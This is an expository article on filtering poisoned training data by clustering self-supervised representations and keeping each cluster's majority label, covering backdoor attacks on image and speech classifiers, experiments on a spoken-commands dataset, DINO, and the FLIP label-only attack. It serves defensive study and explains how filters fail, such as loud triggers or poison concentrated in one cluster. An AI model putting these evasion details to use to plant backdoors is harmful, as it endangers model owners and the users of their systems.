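# Filtering poisoned training data by clustering representations and keeping each cluster's majority label

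## Poisoned training data and how a cluster vote removes it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. A classifier learns to sort photographs or sound recordings into classes by training on a large collection of samples, called a training set, in which each sample has a label naming its class. Few organisations produce all their training data themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how dataset builders gather material from unvetted web sources, where an outsider can plant corrupted samples for the collecting software to pick up.

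An attacker who controls part of a training set can use it to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's *trigger*, such as a sticker in a photograph or a handclap in a recording. The cluster vote is one of a family of defences that look for the altered samples and remove them before training starts. It turns every sample into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and drops each sample whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster.

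### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a road-sign classifier to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carry a small yellow sticker, the *trigger*. Stop signs are the *source class*, whose triggered inputs the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and speed-limit signs are the *target class*, which the attacker wants it to output instead. The attacker pastes the sticker onto some photographs of stop signs, changes their labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and puts these *poisoned samples* back into the training set. The owner then trains a classifier, the *victim model*, on the mixture. Goldblum and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2017, using a yellow sticker to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign.

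Apart from the sticker, nothing in the picture supports the new label, so training pushes the model to rely on the sticker. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, give a short argument for how strong that reliance must become. Consider a linear classifier, which scores an input $x$ for class $c$ as the inner product $w_c \cdot x$, and suppose that training gives every sample's label a score at least $\tau$ above all the others. Let $x$ be a clean image of source class $s$, let $\Delta$ be the trigger, and let $t$ be the target class. The poisoned sample $x + \Delta$ carries the label $t$, so

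$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot (x + \Delta) \geq \tau.$$

If the model also classifies the clean image correctly by the same margin, then

$$(w_s - w_t) \cdot x \geq \tau.$$

Adding the two lines cancels $x$ and leaves

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot \Delta \geq 2\tau.$$

The trigger alone must shift the score towards the target class by at least $2\tau$, twice the margin required of the whole clean image. The derivation covers only linear models. Wang and colleagues say it "loosely suggests" the effect, which they then confirm by experiment on a deep network.

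The model still classifies photographs without the sticker correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the attack to the owner. The attacker also doesn't need many samples. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which 50 poisoned images were enough to make the model assign more than 90% of triggered test images to the target class.

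The attack on the stop signs is a *dirty-label attack*, in which the attacker alters the content and also attaches a false label. Its weakness is that anyone who looks at the pictures can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is mislabelled.

In a *clean-label attack*, the poisoned examples have correct labels. For example, the attacker adds the sticker to genuine speed-limit signs and keeps the label "speed limit". The attacker may first distort the pictures slightly to make their normal features harder to learn, so that the model depends on the sticker. Goldblum and colleagues trace this method to work by Turner and colleagues in 2019. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used a clean-label attack on a spoken language understanding (SLU) system and reached a 99.8% success rate by poisoning 10% of its training data.

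A *label-only attack* changes the labels but not the content. For example, an attacker might relabel some unaltered photographs of stop signs as "speed limit". *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, calls this label-flip poisoning. It usually causes the model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. It uses no trigger, so it doesn't create a backdoor in the strict sense. A defender can't distinguish these samples from accidental labelling errors.

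### What the defender has

The defender has little more than the samples and their labels. Cinà and colleagues list four resources that a defence may use: the (possibly poisoned) training data, a separate set of clean data, control over the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. Filters that work before training, which they call training data sanitization, need the training data and only in a few cases the clean data. Trusted clean data is often scarce, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists limited access to it among the practical constraints on defenders.

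The defender also does not know the trigger, so they cannot search for yellow stickers. They do not know which classes the attacker chose, so they must treat every class as suspect. They do not know how many samples are poisoned, or whether any are, so they have no basis for a rule such as "remove the 500 most suspicious samples."

A network trained on poisoned labels may learn the backdoor, and its representations would then be unreliable for finding the poisoned examples. The cluster vote therefore uses vectors computed without the labels.

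### The procedure, and a case with ten samples

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) published the four-step procedure in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* and tested it on a dataset of spoken commands.

1. Embed. A neural network computes a vector for every training sample, its *representation* (also called an embedding). The network comes from *self-supervised learning*, which trains it on the samples without any labels, for example by teaching it to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image. A possible substitute is a *frozen encoder*, a network that somebody trained beforehand on other data and that the defender uses unchanged.
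2. Cluster. An algorithm such as k-means sorts the vectors into $K$ groups. K-means starts from $K$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster.
4. Discard every sample whose label differs from the most common one in its cluster, and train the victim model on the rest.

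The labels enter only at step 3. By then each sample already has its place, so a false label cannot move it.

Suppose the road-sign dataset holds ten photographs and the network represents each with two numbers (real representations have hundreds). With $K = 2$, k-means puts one centre at (1.16, 4.10) and the other at (3.90, 1.06).

| Sample | Photograph | Label in the data | Representation | Cluster | Outcome |
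|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop sign | stop | (1.0, 4.0) | A | kept |
| 2 | stop sign | stop | (1.3, 4.4) | A | kept |
| 3 | stop sign | stop | (0.8, 4.3) | A | kept |
| 4 | stop sign | stop | (1.2, 3.7) | A | kept |
| 5 | stop sign with sticker | speed limit | (1.5, 4.1) | A | discarded |
| 6 | speed-limit sign | speed limit | (4.0, 1.0) | B | kept |
| 7 | speed-limit sign | speed limit | (4.3, 1.2) | B | kept |
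| 8 | speed-limit sign | speed limit | (3.8, 0.7) | B | kept |
| 9 | speed-limit sign | speed limit | (4.2, 0.8) | B | kept |
| 10 | stop sign, bleached by the sun | stop | (3.2, 1.6) | B | discarded |

Sample 5 is poisoned, but the sticker has barely moved its vector, so it sits among the other stop signs in cluster A, where its label loses the vote four to one. Sample 10 is clean and correctly labelled, but the sun has turned the sign nearly white. Its vector lies 0.88 from the centre of B and 3.23 from the centre of A, and its label loses the vote in cluster B, also four to one. The filter cannot tell the two samples apart, because each has a label that differs from all the others in its cluster. Losing sample 10 does harm, since faded stop signs are rare and the victim model now has one fewer to learn from.

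### Two assumptions

The vote removed sample 5 because its vector was close to those of the other stop signs. The method's first assumption is that a poisoned sample lies near samples of its true class. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because a trigger is usually a small change, most of the image still belongs to the source class, and training without labels does not particularly favour features of the trigger. Their related filter, which compares each sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours instead of a cluster, rejected about 97% of 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. This supports the assumption reasonably well, but the result comes from a different rule and from images with one kind of trigger.

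This assumption does not always hold. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) presents a defence for unlabelled data that relies on the opposite assumption, that poisoned images cluster together. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes how attackers now also target self-supervised encoders themselves. If the sticker had moved sample 5 into cluster B, its false label would have matched the cluster's majority label, and the filter would have kept the sample.

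The second assumption is that correctly labelled samples outnumber the poisoned ones in the place where the poison lands. To be exact about it, consider a cluster with $a$ correctly labelled samples of the source class, $p$ poisoned samples that carry the target label, and $b$ genuine samples of the target class that happen to fall there too. If no other label is more common, the vote discards the poison when

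$$a > p + b.$$

In cluster A, the inequality is 4 > 1 + 0. If an attacker adds four more stickered stop signs at about the same spot, the cluster has four honest samples and five poisoned ones, so its most common label becomes "speed limit". The filter then keeps all five poisoned samples and discards the four honest stop signs, leaving the defender worse off than before.

This condition applies to each cluster separately. Poison that makes up a tenth of the source class is outvoted if it is spread evenly over that class's clusters, but the same amount can form a majority if it is concentrated in one small cluster. A defender who looks only at the overall share of poison would miss this.

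### Where the idea came from

Long before poisoned training sets were a concern, Wilson (1972), in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, proposed deleting every sample whose class disagrees with the most common class among its $K$ nearest neighbours. A new input then takes the class of the nearest remaining sample. Wilson called this the modified K-nearest neighbor rule, and *Convergence of the edited nearest neighbor* describes it as the "edited" rule, which became its usual name.

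Wilson edited the data to improve classification. Where two classes overlap, a few samples of each lie well inside the other's region, and a rule that copies the label of the nearest sample will copy theirs too. Editing removes these samples. In one of Wilson's calculated examples, with two well-separated classes and three neighbours, the edited rule's error came within about 10 percent of the Bayes risk, the lowest error that any rule can reach. Wilson deleted correctly labelled but untypical samples on purpose, because a nearest-neighbour rule does better without them. That reason does not apply to a security filter whose output is used to train a neural network, so there the same deletions count as damage.

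Security researchers have used a similar idea against poisoned data. Cinà and colleagues explain that data sanitization works on the premise that a poisoned sample must differ from the rest of the data to affect training, and that this difference may make it detectable. Goldblum and colleagues describe two early filters. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues removed points far from their class average. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues countered attacks that change only the labels by giving each sample the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Wilson's rule is similar, but it deletes the sample instead of correcting its label.

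Filters that compare raw inputs work poorly on images, because two photographs of the same sign can differ in almost every pixel. Researchers therefore turned to the vectors inside a neural network. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, groups the internal activations of a network trained on the suspect data, but that network has learned from the false labels. In 2022, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking a neighbour vote on self-supervised representations, which are learned without labels. Thebaud and colleagues replaced the neighbours with clusters in 2023. One vote then decides the outcome for every sample in a cluster, including those near its edge, whereas a neighbour vote is taken separately for each sample.

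### Four measures

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered source-class test inputs that the victim model assigns to the target class. If the defender's test set has 400 stop signs with the sticker and the model classifies 380 of them as speed-limit signs, the rate is 95%. A good filter lowers this rate close to that of a model trained on clean data, which may not be zero because that model also misclassifies a few signs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the victim model classifies correctly, and it shows whether the filter has removed too much useful data.

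The other two describe the filter itself:

$$\text{poison removed} = \frac{\text{poisoned samples discarded}}{\text{all poisoned samples}}, \qquad \text{clean data removed} = \frac{\text{unaltered samples discarded}}{\text{all unaltered samples}}.$$

The filter's recall is the share of poisoned samples it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean samples it removes. In the ten-sample case, it removed 1 of 1 poisoned samples (100%) and 1 of 9 clean ones (11%). Calculating either rate requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know because they poisoned the data themselves, but a defender with a suspect dataset does not and has to judge the filter by other means.

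Published numbers do not always follow these definitions. Abbasi and colleagues define the attack success rate over triggered inputs drawn from the whole test distribution, while Thebaud and colleagues count only the source class. The accuracy that Thebaud and colleagues report is not clean accuracy, because every source-class recording in their test set carries the trigger. A successful attack therefore lowers the reported accuracy directly.

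## The whole procedure on a spoken-commands dataset

Most of the direct evidence for the cluster vote comes from the experiments in which Thebaud and colleagues introduced it. Brno University of Technology's publication catalogue lists their paper in the proceedings of the IEEE Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding Workshop in Taipei, released on 16 December 2023. A copy appeared on arXiv only in June 2026.

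### The dataset and the attack

The experiments use the public dataset from *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018), which contains 105,829 recordings of 35 words by 2,618 speakers. Volunteers read single words into phone and laptop microphones, and each recording lasts at most one second. A crowd worker listened to each clip and typed the word they heard, and Warden dropped the clip if the answer differed from the expected word. The labels were therefore fairly reliable before any poisoning, though only one person checked each clip.

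The classifier has to recognise ten command words, such as "left", "stop" and "yes". An eleventh class, "unknown", covers all other words, and a twelfth covers silence. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes the dataset split into 85,511 recordings for training, 10,102 for validation and 4,890 for testing. "Unknown" has about 54,000 recordings, or 63% of the training set, while no single word has more than 4,052 in the whole collection. The test set is divided equally among the twelve classes, with about 408 recordings each.

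In the main attack, the source class is "unknown" and the target class is "left". Thebaud and colleagues took a tenth of the "unknown" recordings, mixed a handclap at 10% volume into the start of each, and relabeled them "left". This produced 5,407 poisoned samples, or 6.3% of the training set. The victim model is a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network that can also classify sound.

At least 58% of the training samples labelled "left", the target class, are poisoned, because the full collection contains only 3,801 genuine recordings of the word and some of those belong to the test and validation sets. The source class has nine clean samples for every poisoned one, so the correct label should easily win a vote among neighbours of the same true class, as long as the clap does not move the poisoned samples away from the clean ones.

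### Two rounds of clustering

Thebaud and colleagues first trained the network that computes the representations. They used DINO (short for "distillation with no labels"), a self-supervised method in which one network learns to match another's output on differently altered copies of the same sample. They trained the network for 70 epochs, or passes through the data, on the poisoned training set. The defender therefore needs no clean recordings, but the network's training data includes all 5,407 claps.

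K-means then sorted the vectors into 1,000 clusters, averaging about 86 recordings each, and the first vote followed. The study also tried values of $K$ from 12 to 10,000. With 12 clusters, the average cluster would hold about 7,100 recordings, more than any command word has, so most commands would have to share a cluster with other words. With 10,000 clusters, the average would be fewer than nine recordings.

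The procedure could stop after this vote, and the study reports that version separately. The full version adds a second round based on *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which uses labels to decide which differences between vectors matter. LDA looks for directions along which the classes lie far apart while the members of each class stay close together. For a direction $w$, it computes

$$J(w) = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w},$$

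where $S_B$ measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and $S_W$ measures how far the samples lie from their own class's average. LDA keeps the directions with the highest ratios and drops the rest. With twelve classes there are at most eleven useful directions.

Suppose that one direction in the representation varies with the vowel in a word and another varies with background noise. Along the vowel direction, the averages of two words are 4 units apart and the recordings of each word have a spread of 1 unit. Along the noise direction, the averages are 1 unit apart and the spread is 5 units. Up to a constant, the ratio of between-word variance to within-word variance is $4^2/1^2 = 16$ for the vowel direction and $1^2/5^2 = 0.04$ for the noise direction. K-means on the original vectors would group the recordings mainly by noise, because they differ most along that direction.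 After LDA, which favors directions with a high ratio, k-means would group them by vowel.

Thebaud and colleagues fitted LDA on the samples that survived the first vote, then clustered the transformed vectors and voted again. The two-round version discards less clean data than the first round alone, so the second vote must also be able to readmit samples that the first rejected.

The order of the steps matters because LDA relies on the labels. If the first vote removes most of the poison, nearly all the remaining labels are correct and LDA learns what distinguishes the words. If the first vote misses the poison, thousands of recordings labelled "left" still contain a clap, and LDA may treat the clap as a feature of the word and move the poisoned samples closer to the genuine ones. The second round is therefore likely to help only if the first vote worked.

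The procedure takes computing time because the defender has to train one network for the representations and cluster 85,511 vectors twice before training the classifier. According to *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models* (2025), defences that require computing representations and retraining are effective but resource-intensive.

### Results against the main attack

Without a defence, the attack success rate was 99.75%. The K-means vote alone reduced it to 1.72%, and the version with LDA reduced it to 0.25%. The test set has about 408 triggered recordings, so these rates correspond to 407, 7 and 1 recordings. A difference of six recordings is weak evidence that the second round makes the model safer, and the clean data it saves is a better reason to use it.

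The full procedure removed 99.72% of the poison and 5.50% of the clean data. In samples, that comes to:

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 15 | 5,392 | 5,407 |
| Clean | about 75,700 | about 4,400 | 80,104 |

Only about 55% of the discarded recordings were poisoned, because even a small false-positive rate removes many clean recordings when the clean set is almost fifteen times the size of the poisoned one. A defender therefore can't assume that a discarded recording was poisoned.

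The study compares the procedure with four other filters. Armory, a toolkit that tests models against attacks, lists all four as baseline defences in its *Scenarios* documentation. The first, the perfect filter, removes every poisoned sample and nothing else. According to Armory's *Poisoning*, this requires information about which samples are poisoned, which real defences do not have. Its result is the best that any filter could achieve.

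Comparison with a random filter shows how much of a result comes from training on less data. The full procedure discards 11.5% of the training set. Discarding as many samples at random would leave about 4,800 poisoned ones, far more than the attack needs.

The remaining two are activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for a suspicious group among samples that share a label. Thebaud and colleagues report that their procedure removed more poisoned data and less clean data than the baseline defences.

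These two may have been at a disadvantage because they expect poison to be a minority of its class, and it was the majority of the "left" class. A second study suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*, Mehlman, Shi and colleagues limited each class of the same dataset to about 3,000 recordings, added a clap to a tenth of a mixed "other" class, and relabeled those recordings as class 2. The poison made up only about a tenth of the target class, yet both baselines still missed many poisoned samples or flagged many clean ones.

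### How few poisoned samples are enough

Thebaud and colleagues also measured how the attack success rate changes with the number of poisoned recordings left in the training set. A few dozen among some 80,000 clean ones were enough to raise the rate sharply. Accuracy stayed at about 94.7% throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the poisoning.

To see how much chance affects the result, they repeated the experiment with ten different filterings, each removing 99.0% of the poison and leaving 54 poisoned samples. The standard deviation was 5.80 percentage points for the attack success rate and 0.57 points for accuracy. The main result, with 15 poisoned samples left, is not far below the range where the attack starts to work. With this much poison in the data, a filter that removes 99% of it may still leave a working backdoor, so the number of poisoned samples left is a better measure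 of the danger than the percentage removed.

### The cost when there is no attack

On a dataset without poison, the filter discarded 5.45% of the training data, or about 4,660 recordings. Accuracy fell from 94.56% to 93.76%, which is about 39 more errors on the 4,890 test recordings. This 0.80-point drop is not much larger than the 0.57-point variation between repeated runs, so the true drop could be somewhat smaller or larger.

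The filter discards almost the same share of clean data with and without the attack (5.50% and 5.45%), so most of this loss must come from ordinary recordings that fall into a cluster dominated by another word. If the discarded recordings come mainly from speakers with unusual accents, for instance, the model could become worse for those speakers with little change in average accuracy.

### Other classes and other triggers

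The study repeated the full procedure against ten variations of the attack. In the table below, unless otherwise noted, the trigger is a clap at 10% volume at the start of the recording, the source class is "unknown", and the target class is "left". The study identifies some classes only by number. "Left" is class 2, which fits alphabetical order counted from zero, so classes 3 and 5 are probably "no" and "on". The numbers of remaining poisoned samples are calculated from the published percentages.

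| Attack | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered | Poison removed | Poisoned samples left | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 99.75% | 0.25% | 99.72% | 15 | 5.50% |
| Target class 5 | 99.51% | 7.60% | 99.80% | 11 | 6.08% |
| Source class 3 | 99.51% | 0.25% | 99.68% | 1 | 5.37% |
| Source class 3, target class 5 | 100.0% | 0.00% | 100.0% | 0 | 5.31% |
| Clap at 2% volume | 100.0% | 0.49% | 99.82% | 10 | 5.83% |
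| Clap at 50% volume | 100.0% | 99.51% | 0.02% | 5,406 | 5.83% |
| Clap at a random position | 97.30% | 0.25% | 99.85% | 8 | 5.72% |
| Whistle | 99.02% | 1.23% | 99.82% | 10 | 5.72% |
| Music over the whole recording | 98.28% | 20.83% | 98.61% | 75 | 5.71% |
| Bark | 99.75% | 22.06% | 97.56% | 132 | 7.98% |
| Two target classes, 2 and 5 | 99.63% | 0.37% | 99.70% | 16 | 5.27% |

The filter kept the attack success rate below 10% in eight of the eleven cases. It worked when the clap was much quieter, when it came at a random position, and when the attacker split the poison between two target classes. It also worked when the source class was a single command word. Those attacks used at most about 400 poisoned samples, less than half a percent of the training set, and still succeeded almost every time against an undefended model.

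The filter also removed about 98% of the poison when the trigger was music or the bark, but it left 75 poisoned samples with music and 132 with the bark, and more than a fifth of the triggered test recordings were still classified as the target class. This fits the earlier finding that a few dozen poisoned samples are enough for an attack to work. The attack on class 5 fits less well, because it succeeded 7.60% of the time with only 11 samples left, while the main attack succeeded 0.25% of the time with 15 left. Chance in training may explain the gap, or some of the remaining samples may have been more effective.

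When the trigger was a clap at 50% volume, the filter removed only one of the 5,407 poisoned samples. A loud trigger can dominate the representation, so that recordings with a clap cluster together and their false label becomes the cluster's majority label. The filter also discarded about 4,670 clean recordings, and accuracy fell from 86.85% to 82.86%.

The study tested claps at 2%, 10% and 50% volume, so the filter starts to fail somewhere between 10% and 50%. The exact point matters in practice because an attacker who knows about the filter can turn up the volume. The only obvious drawback for the attacker is that a person listening to the recordings would be more likely to notice the clap.

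### Removing samples from only one class

Most of the clean data that the filter discards is unrelated to the attack. If the attacker gives every poisoned sample the same false label, the defender can try to identify the affected class and limit removal to that class. Thebaud and colleagues tested this variant on every attack. Against the main attack, it reduced the clean data removed from 5.50% to 0.26%, or from about 4,400 recordings to about 210.

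The saving depends on choosing the right class. The table compares the two versions on six attacks. Its last column gives the highest accuracy possible given the attack success rate.

| Attack | Attack success, all classes | Attack success, one class | Clean data removed, one class | Reported accuracy, one class | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 0.25% | 5.15% | 0.26% | 94.93% | 99.6% |
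| Target class 5 | 7.60% | 36.03% | 0.46% | 97.55% | 97.0% |
| Source class 3 | 0.25% | 97.53% | 1.47% | 93.60% | 91.9% |
| Source class 3, target class 5 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.41% | 94.74% | 100.0% |
| Clap at 50% volume | 99.51% | 100.0% | 1.45% | 95.77% | 91.7% |
| Music | 20.83% | 31.62% | 0.30% | 94.79% | 97.4% |

In the attack from class 3 to "left", the procedure chose the wrong class. The poison stayed in the training set, and the attack success rate was 97.53%, compared with 0.25% with the full filter. The filter removed 1.47% of the clean data, compared with 1.45% for the loud clap and 1.39% with no attack. These similar figures suggest that the procedure chose the same unpoisoned class each time, perhaps because that class always has many rejected samples. An attack from a small source class adds only a few hundred more, which may be too few to stand out.

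The attack success rate also rose in cases where the choice seems to have been right. For target class 5, it rose from 7.60% to 36.03%, even though restoring clean samples in other classes should not bring back any poison. Variation between training runs could account for part of this rise, but the rise is much larger than the standard deviation of 5.80 points measured with 54 samples left.

Mehlman and colleagues developed a more explicit way to find the affected class. Without using labels, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct recordings. They then used k-means to split each class's vectors into two groups, fitted a normal distribution to each group, and measured how poorly each distribution predicted the other group. The two groups should look alike in a clean class, but in a poisoned class the genuine and false members should form groups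 whose distributions predict each other's members badly, giving the class a high score.

In the main experiment, the poisoned class scored almost twice as high as the others. Removing the suspicious group reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5%, while accuracy on unaltered test data rose from 89% to 91%. Across 220 different attacks and 100 runs without poison, the score separated poisoned from clean classes with an area under the curve of about 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

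Most of its failures came when a clap attack targeted the "other" class. That class contains many different words, so its two groups differ even without poison. A score like this could help a defender check which class to filter after a cluster vote, but neither study combined the two methods. Until someone does, filtering every class is safer, because guessing the wrong class leaves the whole attack in place.

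### Problems with the reported accuracy

Because Thebaud and colleagues measure accuracy with the trigger on every source-class recording, about a twelfth of the test set, it cannot exceed

$$100\% - \frac{\text{attack success rate}}{12}.$$

The undefended model's accuracy of 86.91% is low mostly because it gets almost all the triggered recordings wrong. On the remaining eleven classes it is right about 94.8% of the time, which is normal for this dataset.

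Three of the accuracies for the one-class version exceed the limit. The clearest case is the loud clap, where the attack success rate is 100% and the reported accuracy is 95.77%, above the maximum possible 91.7%. The figures for source class 3 and target class 5 are also too high. These accuracies may come from a test set without triggers, but that would not easily account for the 97.55% in the second row, since a model trained on completely clean data reached only 94.56%. The 98.28% accuracy reported for the full filter against the attack on two target classes has a similar problem.

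These errors affect the paper's claim that the one-class version raises accuracy by an average of 3.40%. The published figures for the eleven attacks give an average gain of 3.1 points, and more than a third of the total gain comes from the loud clap, where the reported accuracy is impossible. The one-class version clearly saves clean data when it chooses the right class, but the size of its accuracy gain is uncertain.

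Two other results are puzzling but possible. First, accuracy against the main attack is lower with LDA than without it, although LDA removes less clean data and fewer attacks succeed. Second, accuracy with LDA is 91.37% against this attack, compared with 93.76% when the same filter runs on a dataset without poison. The difference is about 117 test recordings, and successful attacks account for only one of them. Some of the others may be triggered recordings that the model misclassified as something other than "left". Such mistakes reduce accuracy but do not count towards the attack success rate, so a rate near zero does not prove that the trigger has become harmless.

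## Choosing the representation to cluster

The cluster vote removes a poisoned sample only if its vector lies among the vectors of its true class, which depends largely on the network that computes them. A defender can take the vectors from a classifier trained on the suspect data and its labels, from a self-supervised network trained on the same data, or from a frozen encoder. These options differ in how much compute they need and how much an attacker can interfere with them.

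### What the attacker can influence

The most familiar source of vectors is the layer just before a trained classifier's output, where members of each class are close together. The attacker influences this network through the labels of the poisoned samples as well as their contents, because training pulls together samples that share a label, even when the label is wrong.

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), Huang, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on poisoned CIFAR-10 photographs and plotted its vectors in two dimensions. The poisoned samples formed their own cluster. Because they all carry the attacker's label, a majority vote within the cluster would keep them all. When Huang and colleagues trained a network on the same photographs without labels, the poisoned samples lay close to samples of their true class.

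False labels don't affect a self-supervised network, but altered contents do. In *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024) measured how far a small patch moves a photograph's vector and found the shift minimal compared with the distances between different photographs. Other triggers had a much larger effect, including a logo stamped on larger photographs, which moved the poisoned samples away from all the clean ones. A cluster vote could miss such samples, as it missed those with loud handclaps in the speech experiments.

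The suspect dataset can't change the weights of a frozen encoder. A trigger still changes the vector of the sample that contains it, but a label-only attack changes no vectors. The remaining risk is that somebody has tampered with the encoder itself. Sabolić and colleagues warn that a defender can't assume a public encoder is clean, because researchers have planted backdoors in similar models.

### How DINO learns

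Thebaud and colleagues trained their speech network with DINO, and a later version for images, DINOv2, is a common frozen encoder. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced the method. It trains two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher:

1. Make several altered copies, or views, of a photograph. Two of them show a large part of it and the others show small parts, with random changes such as blur and shifted colours.
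2. Give every view to the student, but only the large views to the teacher. Each network outputs a long list of scores.
3. Adjust the student so that its output for one view matches the teacher's output for a different view of the same photograph.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

To compare the outputs, DINO turns each list of scores $g(x)$ into probabilities:

$$P(x)_i = \frac{\exp(g(x)_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(g(x)_j / T)}.$$

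The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The student then learns to minimise the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities for a view $x$ and its own for another view $x'$:

$$-\sum_i P_{\text{teacher}}(x)_i \, \log P_{\text{student}}(x')_i.$$

The scores do not correspond to named classes. A student that receives just a dog's head can match the teacher's output for the whole dog only by computing something the two views share. Training on many photographs this way tends to produce similar vectors for similar objects.

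The teacher learns only through the student. After each step, its weights $\theta_t$ become a running average of the student's weights $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\, \theta_t + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_s.$$

At first $\lambda$ is 0.996, so each update sets the teacher's weights to 99.6% of their old values plus 0.4% of the student's. When Caron and colleagues copied the student's weights directly instead, training failed to converge. Averaging many versions of the student gives a better network than any recent version alone. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, the teacher consistently outperforms the student during training, so learning from the teacher's outputs keeps improving the student.

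The two networks could also agree perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph, which would make the vectors useless. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, so that no single score can dominate for all photographs. It also gives the teacher a lower temperature than the student, so that the teacher's probabilities do not all become equal. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.4 become probabilities of 73% and 27% at the student's temperature of 0.1, but 92% and 8% at the teacher's starting temperature of 0.04.

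The speech version that Thebaud and colleagues adapted normally gives the teacher four seconds of a recording and the student two, with different noise and echo added to each. For the short spoken commands, they used one-second segments for both, so the teacher no longer received more of the recording than the student. A handclap is also present in both segments, so the student can use it to match the teacher. This may be partly why a loud clap dominated the representation, although they did not test it.

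A cluster vote requires samples of the same class to lie close together. Caron and colleagues tested this for their self-supervised method, DINO, by classifying each ImageNet photograph by a vote among its nearest neighbours. They also trained a linear classifier on the vectors, which can succeed even when neighbours often belong to different classes. With a small vision transformer, DINO reached 74.5% accuracy in the neighbour test and 77.0% with the linear classifier. The best of three other self-supervised methods reached 66.6% and 73.5%, so DINO's lead was much larger in the neighbour test. With a ResNet-50 network, DINO's neighbour accuracy was only 67.5%, barely above the best alternative. Neighbour accuracy is the more useful measure for a defender comparing encoders because it is closer to what the vote requires.

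### FLIP, a backdoor made only of false labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested how much the choice of representation matters by running the same checks on vectors from different networks. They used FLIP, an attack that changes only training labels but, unlike ordinary label flipping, plants a backdoor. In FLIP, which Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) designed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, the trigger appears only when the attacker uses the finished model.

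The attacker first makes a private copy of the dataset, adds the trigger to some images, and relabels them as the target class. Models trained on this copy learn the backdoor, and the attacker records how their weights change during training. The attacker then returns to the unaltered images and adjusts their labels, allowing mixtures such as 70% dog and 30% cat, until training a model on them changes its weights in almost the same way. Finally, the attacker picks the images whose adjusted labels lean most strongly towards a wrong class and relabels each one as that class. All other images keep their true labels.

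Dey and Islam changed 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, or 3%. The trigger was a faint wave pattern across almost the whole image. In the truck-to-deer attack, the model classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. Jha and colleagues found that simpler ways of choosing the labels needed about ten times as many changes.

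In the attack from dog to cat, 1,416 of the relabeled images show dogs and 1,499 of the new labels are "cat". About 28% of the 5,000 dogs in the training set therefore have a false label. If these dogs were spread evenly over clusters that contain only dogs, their false labels would be in the minority in each cluster. But dogs and cats look alike, and in a cluster that also contains many cats, the false labels and the correct cat labels could together form the majority.

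### The same check on different features

Dey and Islam gave each image a suspicion score equal to the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. They kept the attack, the labels and the scoring method fixed, and changed only the network that computed the vectors. They compared a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels, the same network trained on the true labels, and two sizes of DINOv2 used without further training.

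They measured the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two poisoned samples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The poisoned sample scores higher in five of the six poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

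On the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check reached 0.546 with the poisoned network, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It reached 0.967 with the smaller DINOv2 encoder and 0.995 with the network trained on true labels.

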